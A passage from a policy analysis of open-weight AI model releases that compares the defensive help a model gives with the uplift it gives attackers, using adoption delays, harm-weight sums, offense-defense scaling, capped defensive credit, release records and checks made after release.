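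The formula assumes that defenders who are still working are as likely to finish in the first week as in any later week, but real deployment involves purchasing, testing and scheduled updates, which take time. If deployment always took exactly seven months, a six-month window would never work, and an eight-month window would work about 57% of the time, which is the probability that attackers still have no substitute after seven months. The formula also covers only a single deployment and leaves out faulty patches and leaks from the selected defenders. An assessor has to multiply the result by the share of the exposed software that those defenders look after. If they look after 40% of it, a 52% chance of success protects about 21% of the exposed software on average.

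Some maintainers doubt that secrecy still gives them much time to fix flaws. Willy Tarreau maintains HAProxy, a program that spreads web traffic across servers. He argues that an embargo, in which researchers keep a flaw secret while the software's maker prepares a fix, is pointless if widely available tools can find the flaw, because somebody else may publish it the next day. By the same reasoning, a defender-first window helps only with flaws that the new model can find and public models can't.

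Commey recommends tying the window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date. This would stop a developer from claiming credit for months in which nothing happened. But it could let one slow partner delay the release while attackers find substitutes, so the developer would still need a deadline.

### Attackers also need time

An assessor who accounts for these delays may still overstate the harm by assuming that attackers start using the model on the day of its release.

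Attackers need chips and staff too. They have to find targets, turn a flaw into an exploit and avoid detection long enough to steal something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks alone, so people still had to direct them and correct their errors. Some experimental malware used a hosted model to write new code while it ran, but the provider could stop this by closing the account, and the models were too large to build into the malware. JadePuffer and the PaperCut campaign, both later in the year, suggest that the quickest attackers have since overcome some of these difficulties, but they do not show how long an ordinary criminal takes.

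Commey's model can include a delay for each side. Suppose a group can use the released model only after a fixed delay, but may obtain a substitute in the meantime. With Commey's rates of 0.70 a year for defenders and 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, the release gives each group the following extra months of use, on average, in the first year:

| Delay before the group can use the model | Defenders | Sophisticated attackers |
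|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| 3 months | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| 6 months | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 9 months | 1.6 | 1.3 |

If defenders take six months to adopt the model and the assessor assumes that attackers adopt it immediately, attackers appear to gain more than twice as much use from the release as defenders. If attackers also take six months, defenders gain slightly more. If attackers take three months, defenders have to adopt it within about four to gain as much. Opportunistic attackers, who have no substitute for the model, gain six months of use even after a six-month delay. Allowing for that delay lowers the estimate of harm, but they still gain more extra use than any other group.

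Which attackers' delay to use depends on the flaw. If anyone on the internet can reach the vulnerable system, the fastest attacker's delay is the one to use, and the PaperCut case suggests planning for hours. If an intruder needs inside knowledge or has to choose targets one at a time, the typical attacker's delay is a better guide. When Commey varied the delays on both sides between zero and nine months, publishing immediately with safeguards did better than giving defenders access first only when defenders started using the weights sooner than sophisticated attackers did.

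## Weighing defensive help against attacker uplift

By this stage an assessor has estimated how much capability a release adds for defenders and for each group of attackers, and how many defenders will be using it by a given date. She needs a weight for each group before she can compare these estimates, because the same capability does different amounts of good or harm depending on who has it.

### The sum

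Commey compares the harm that defenders prevent with the harm that attackers cause, and adds a cost to the attackers' side because nobody can take the weights back. Commey's comparison has no term for adoption, so the version below multiplies the defenders' side by one. Releasing the model looks better than withholding it if

A × W_D × C_D > W_S × C_S + W_O × C_O + I.

- C_D, C_S and C_O are the capability that the release adds for defenders, sophisticated attackers and opportunistic attackers by a chosen date, called the horizon. A value of 1 means that the whole group would otherwise have had nothing and now has a fully useful model.
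- A is adoption, the share of the defenders' added capability that is protecting something by that date.
- W_D is the harm that defenders prevent with one unit of capability in use. W_S and W_O are the harm that each group of attackers causes with one unit. Each weight covers a whole group, so it rises with the number of people in the group.
- I is the expected loss from being unable to recall the weights, apart from the misuse already counted. For example, somebody may discover a dangerous ability after release that the owner of a hosted model could have switched off.

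The example below uses a one-year horizon and the added capability calculated from Commey's illustrative waiting times for substitutes. The harm weights and the irreversibility cost are invented.

| | Added capability | Harm per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders, at full adoption | 0.50 | 10 | 4.97 |
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.39 | 3 | 1.16 |
| Opportunistic attackers | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
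| Irreversibility | | | 0.50 |

The products use unrounded capabilities. If every defender adopts the model, the release prevents 4.97 units of harm and causes 2.16, so publishing reduces harm overall. If 40% adopt it, the release prevents only 1.99 units, which is less than it causes. The harm prevented equals the harm caused when adoption is about 43.5%.

The attackers' gain and the owner's gain have to be measured from the same baseline. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, the assessor can subtract the owner's 50 patches from the 44 extra flaws on the attackers' side, which correctly leaves the owner six flaws better off. But if her figure for the attackers already accounts for the patches, subtracting them would count them twice.

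### Changing the weights and the delays

The result depends heavily on the invented weights. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change | Adoption needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 43.5% |
| Harm by opportunistic attackers doubles, to 1 | 54% |
| Irreversibility cost doubles, to 1 | 54% |
| Harm by sophisticated attackers doubles, to 6 | 67% |
| Harm prevented by defenders halves, to 5 | 87% |

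If defenders prevent less than about 4.35 units of harm for each unit of capability, the release does more harm than good even if every defender adopts the model. Opportunistic attackers matter more than their low weight suggests. They gain the full unit of capability, so each point added to their weight raises the adoption needed to break even by about 20 percentage points, compared with 8 for sophisticated attackers.

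The 40% case also allows for slow defenders but assumes that every attacker uses the model. If only 40% of the attackers' added capability is in use by the end of the year, the harm from attackers falls from 1.66 to 0.66. Including irreversibility brings the total to 1.16, which 40% adoption by defenders more than offsets.

That comparison still describes only the last day of the year, whereas harm accumulates throughout it. The assessor can instead use each group's average added capability over the year, which is the extra months of use from the earlier table of delays, divided by 12. With the same weights, the results are:

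| Defenders' delay | Attackers' delay | Harm prevented | Harm caused, including irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.19 | 2.94 |
| 6 months | None | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2.97 | 2.14 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2.97 | 1.49 |
| 9 months | 3 months | 1.36 | 2.14 |

If only defenders are delayed by six months, the harm the release prevents and the harm it causes are almost equal. If attackers are delayed by six months too, the release prevents twice as much harm as it causes, but only if every defender eventually adopts the model. If half of them never do, the two sides are equal, at about 1.49. The irreversibility cost stays at 0.5 in every row because the weights are public from the first day, whether or not anyone uses them.

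### Commey's threshold and four policies

Another way to use the same quantities is to ask how easily attackers would have to find substitutes before publishing beat withholding. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey shows that the case for broad release improves steadily as sophisticated attackers get substitutes faster, since withholding the model then denies them less. Broad release becomes the better choice once their rate passes

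λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ).

Here ρ is the discount rate, which sets how much less a later year's harm counts than this year's. θ is how much worse release would be than controlled access if sophisticated attackers could never get a substitute, divided by the total harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and a θ of 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so release is better if these attackers would wait less than about 2.9 years on average for a substitute. With a θ of 0.8, the average wait would have to be less than nine months.

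The threshold θ may not fall between 0 and 1. If opportunistic misuse or the irreversibility cost is large enough, θ is 1 or more, and controlled access is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If the benefits of openness are large enough, θ is 0 or less, and release is better even if those attackers never find a substitute. The speed of foreign rivals is therefore not enough on its own to justify publishing a model.

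The full model lets harm rise faster than capability and compares four policies. Scores have no natural unit, and a higher one is better.

| Policy | Score with Commey's starting values | Tends to win when |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.46 | Opportunistic misuse is severe and attackers find substitutes slowly |
| Defender-first window, then public release | −1.07 | Opportunistic misuse is fairly high |
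| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.11 | Opportunistic misuse is moderate |
| Immediate release with few restrictions | −1.96 | Opportunistic misuse is very low |

Safeguards help in this model even though sophisticated attackers remove them. With Commey's starting values, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' benefit by 13%. The best window lasts 1.72 years, close to the model's two-year maximum, so Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation.

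Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Immediate release with safeguards ranked first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and release with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges of values that Commey chose to try, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access ranked first in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, where it was almost level with immediate release with safeguards at 33.4%. Many of the results were also close. The defender-first window ranked first 642 times, but in 118 of those cases its lead was less than 0.01.

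Benefits of openness unrelated to defence, such as privacy and competition, also affect the ranking. Across the range of values Commey tried for the combined benefits of openness, controlled access's share of wins fell from 31.5% to 6.5%. So an assessor can't cite the 43.6% as evidence that defensive uses outweigh misuse. The paper is better evidence of which inputs matter, since no policy wins everywhere.

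### When both sides get a stronger model

The harm weights describe defenders and attackers at one level of capability. Developers often argue from experience with earlier models, for example that the next open model will help defenders because previous ones have. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, explain why the balance can change as both sides invest more, even if neither gets ahead.

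They model a system with N flaws. An attacker finds a of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes d of them. The expected number of flaws left for the attacker to use is

a × (1 − d/N).

If the system has 100 flaws and both sides always find the same number, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws left for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
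| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. As both search more, the defender eventually finds most of the flaws and leaves the attacker few. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side finds them independently. A model that raises both sides from 10 flaws found to 30 gives the attacker 12 more usable flaws, while one that raises both from 70 to 90 takes 12 away, so an assessor should credit only the second release. To tell which case applies, the assessor needs to know what share of a system's flaws current tools already find, and the tests described earlier suggest that this varies greatly between programs.

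The formula assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If it fixes only half, the attacker is left with 9.5 usable flaws when both sides find 10, 37.5 when both find 50, and 50 when both find all 100. The number never falls as the model gets stronger, so a company that is slow to install patches never reaches the point where a stronger model starts to help.

Other assumptions could change the result in either direction. Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model assumes that the attacker's and defender's searches overlap only by chance and that no new flaws appear during the period. More overlap helps the defender, and they thought automated tools might produce it. They forecast that automated discovery would have an ambiguous effect in the short run, and that defence would win in the long run if the tools let defenders find large majorities of their flaws faster than programmers introduced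 new ones.

The pattern appears when defenders can eventually cover every way to attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders could do this in missile defence, because a ship that fired enough interceptors to block every path would struggle to stop them interfering with one another. Each interceptor may also miss, so if both sides fire twice as many missiles, twice as many get through. Fraud may be more like missile defence than software, because an employee who ignores one fake message can still fall for the next. An assessor who credits a model for defenders' long-run advantage in software therefore shouldn't extend that credit to phishing.

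*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) defines a ratio that divides the insecurity added by an extra unit of the attacker's AI by the insecurity removed by an extra unit of the defender's AI. A ratio below 1 favours the defender. But the ratio rises as the defender deploys more AI, because attackers can gain by degrading the defender's AI tools, and a hospital that relies on such tools has more to lose when they fail. An early advantage can therefore shrink as the hospital invests. The ratio measures only the effect of the next small investment, so it doesn't show who ends up ahead.

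In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) analyze what happens when an attacker and a defender use the same AI model. The developer first decides when each side gets it. The two sides then race over each flaw, and the defender has more to do because users still have to install the patch. Landolt and colleagues found that giving both sides a stronger model at once doesn't help the defender and can make things worse. Giving it to the defender first helps, because the attacker still has the old model.

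This result is a reason to give more weight to who gets access first than to how strong the model is. But it depends on the attacker staying a generation behind until the public release, so it leaves out theft and rival models, which Commey includes. The capability figures were also estimated by a panel of language models instead of human experts. Landolt and colleagues found that releasing to defenders first was best across the range of estimates, but the real values may fall outside that range.

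According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the balance also depends on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards, so the technology alone doesn't determine W_D. A developer can raise W_D by paying for maintainers to check reports, and should get credit for that spending once the maintainers have done the work. The assessor should measure the weights again for each new release, because an earlier advantage or disadvantage may not hold.

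### When a sum is the wrong tool

Suppose the release in the first example also carries a small chance that somebody uses the model to start an epidemic, a harm the assessor values at 10,000 units. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it adds one unit of expected harm, and at full adoption the release still looks worthwhile, at 4.97 against 3.16. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it adds ten units, and the release looks clearly not worthwhile. The decision depends on which probability is right, and no test before release could tell them apart. Even the trial by Hong and colleagues, with 153 people, would probably have missed a doubling in the odds of success.

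Tests are better at detecting dangerous capabilities than at ruling them out. Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive evaluation, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Commey takes the cost of a catastrophe as an input. This is honest, but somebody else must supply the hardest number, and the total then mostly reflects that person's opinion.

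Smaller harms can also be impossible to weigh with the available evidence. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers take to obtain a substitute and how much harm would come from attackers whom only a public release enables. An assessor can still try a range of values. If she knows only that W_D is between 4 and 12, the adoption needed to break even runs from 36% to more than 100%, which is too wide a range to reach a verdict. If every plausible value led to the same verdict, she could rely on it without knowing the exact weight. She should then report the range she tried, since Commey's results show how much the verdict depends on it.

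A favourable total may also combine one group's gain with another's loss. In the first example, banks that run the model might receive most of the benefit from the 4.97 units of prevented harm, while patients of hospitals that don't run it might suffer most of the harm. Those patients didn't choose the release, and they can't claim compensation from a developer whose model an unknown criminal used. Murphy and Stone warn of the same split between companies that can invest in security and the many that lag behind.

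Almost every public decision leaves someone worse off, so harm to one group can't be enough to veto a release. But the assessor can calculate the net effect for each group of potential victims as well as for everyone, so that the decision-maker sees who would be worse off. The developer could then use some of the gain to help those groups, for example by funding patches for hospitals before it publishes the model. If it won't, the decision-maker has a reason to refuse the release, which the total alone would not have shown.

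### Net sums, fixed limits and capped credit

An assessor who doubts the sum can keep the defensive credit but limit how much it may change the decision. In the lock-pick example, the town tolerates at most four extra burglaries a year. Suppose the shop wants to sell an ordinary pick, which adds five burglaries and prevents two, and a powerful one, which adds 20 and is expected to prevent 18. The town could subtract all the prevented burglaries, ignore them, or let them offset at most half of the burglaries each pick adds.

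| | Subtract everything | Ignore prevented burglaries | Offset at most half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pick | 3, so sell | 5, so don't sell | 3, so sell |
| Powerful pick | 2, so sell | 20, so don't sell | 10, so don't sell |

The powerful pick has the better net sum, but it is much more dangerous if the forecast is wrong. If it prevents nine burglaries instead of 18, the town has 11 extra burglaries, almost three times its limit. The cap limits the harm from such errors. Since prevention can offset at most half of the added burglaries, the town never sells a pick that adds more than eight. Even if the pick prevents none, the town has at most twice its limit.

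Ignoring the credit for defensive uses works like the red lines of Tse and colleagues, which suspend a release whatever its benefits. Developers can test a capability before release but can only forecast the harm it will do, so a limit on capability is easier to enforce than a limit on harm. Tse and colleagues also argue for a lower limit on open-weight models than on hosted ones, because nobody can monitor the users of an open-weight model or restore its safeguards after someone removes them.

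A fixed limit has drawbacks too. If it applies to raw capability, it may stop a developer from publishing a model that adds nothing to what Kimi K3 already offers. If it applies to uplift over existing models, a series of small releases can each stay under the limit while their combined uplift exceeds it, unless the developer also measures uplift against a baseline from a fixed earlier date. Either way, the limit will sometimes block a release that would have prevented more harm than it caused.

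The choice should depend on the threat. A fixed limit suits biological weapons, because the harm could be enormous and the defensive benefits are small and slow to arrive. A capped credit suits attacks on software, where the benefits to defenders are real but usually supported only by forecasts. The evidence does not establish half as the right cap, so the decision-maker has to choose a figure and justify it. Benefits already confirmed by records, such as patches that early partners have installed, can reasonably count in full, since the cap is meant to limit reliance on forecasts.

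### What a release record should contain

The assessor can only be held to a forecast that she wrote down. Commey recommends that a developer write a release memorandum that states the horizon, the groups it affects, each group's chance of access with and without the release, the evidence for each conversion rate (how much harm or protection a group gets from a unit of capability) and the events that would reopen the decision. An entry might look like this, with invented figures:

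| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Horizon | 12 months after the weights are public |
| Groups | Regional hospitals without security staff; ransomware gangs with two or three programmers |
| Chance of an adequate model without the release | Hospitals 50%; gangs 60% |
| Chance of an adequate model with the release | Hospitals 70%; gangs 95% |
| Evidence | Hospitals: survey of 200. Gangs: guess by two analysts |
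| Expected protection | 30% of the hospitals install fixes that the model found |
| Reopen if | A comparable model appears, or fewer than 10% of the hospitals have installed fixes after six months |

The groups in such a record are usually described vaguely. Zhang complains that developers often don't state their assumptions about attackers, and proposes describing each group by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and the time it is willing to spend. Zhang wants developers to fix these descriptions before they test the model, as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer whose model gives a lot of help to a skilled gang could decide after testing that it had only been worried about beginners. Describing defenders by the same six attributes would make it harder to treat a small clinic as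 if it had a bank's security team.

The record should also state the decision rule, including any cap on defensive credit, before the results are in. If a developer's policy says that no defensive credit can offset a biological threat, nobody should be able to cite benefits such as protected hospitals to offset one later. The record should label each number as a measurement, an expert guess or a placeholder, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion holds on the measurements alone.

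Commey suggests reopening the decision when a foreign developer publishes comparable weights, the cost of running models falls sharply, somebody removes the safeguards, or defenders fail to deploy the protection the developer promised. Tse and colleagues would also repeat the affected tests after a material change in the training data, the model's tools or the way it is released. These triggers are more useful before the weights are published. During a defender-first window, the developer can delay publication if partners haven't installed their patches. After publication, it can't take the weights back, but reopening the decision can still change the safeguards on hosted versions, the funding for patching, and the decision about the next model.

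### Checking the claim afterwards

The developer making the claim usually gains from release, and rivals that sell hosted access gain from restriction, so someone with no stake in either outcome should hold and check the record.

The simplest check replaces the forecasts with what happened. Suppose the developer in the first example forecast 60% adoption, which gives 2.98 units of harm prevented against 2.16 caused. If a survey a year later finds 25% adoption, defenders prevented only 1.24 units, and the release failed by the developer's own standard. The checker should also update the baseline. If a rival published an equivalent model after four months, only the harm prevented and caused during those four months counts toward the release.

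Download counts measure adoption poorly, because attackers download the model too and many defenders never use what they download. Better evidence would be the number of systems running a fix that someone found with the model, and the time the fix took to reach them. A clearing house for flaw reports could collect this. In July 2026 the White House launched one, Gold Eagle, to check, rank and pass on flaws that people find with AI. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixed the flaws or how much harm the fixes prevented. If Gold Eagle also recorded which model found each flaw, an assessor could compare the patches with the developer's forecast.

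Nobody can watch how attackers use downloaded weights. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect methods, such as tracking abuse of similar hosted models and monitoring modified versions that people publish online. Developers can also hide a mark in a model so that investigators can trace its copies, though attackers may be able to remove it. These methods can reveal that misuse is happening but not how much, and a year without detected misuse is weak evidence that the release was safe. A year without a rare catastrophe is almost no evidence that the release was safe, because the catastrophe probably would not have happened that year even if the risk was far too high.

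The accuracy of a developer's adoption forecast should affect how its next release is assessed. If the developer predicted 40% adoption and recorded adoption is 10%, an assessor could multiply its later forecasts by a quarter until they become more accurate. If the developer kept no records, the assessor has no reason to accept another forecast from it and can set the credit for defensive use to zero. This gives a developer that wants to publish another model a reason to collect the evidence before anyone asks for it.
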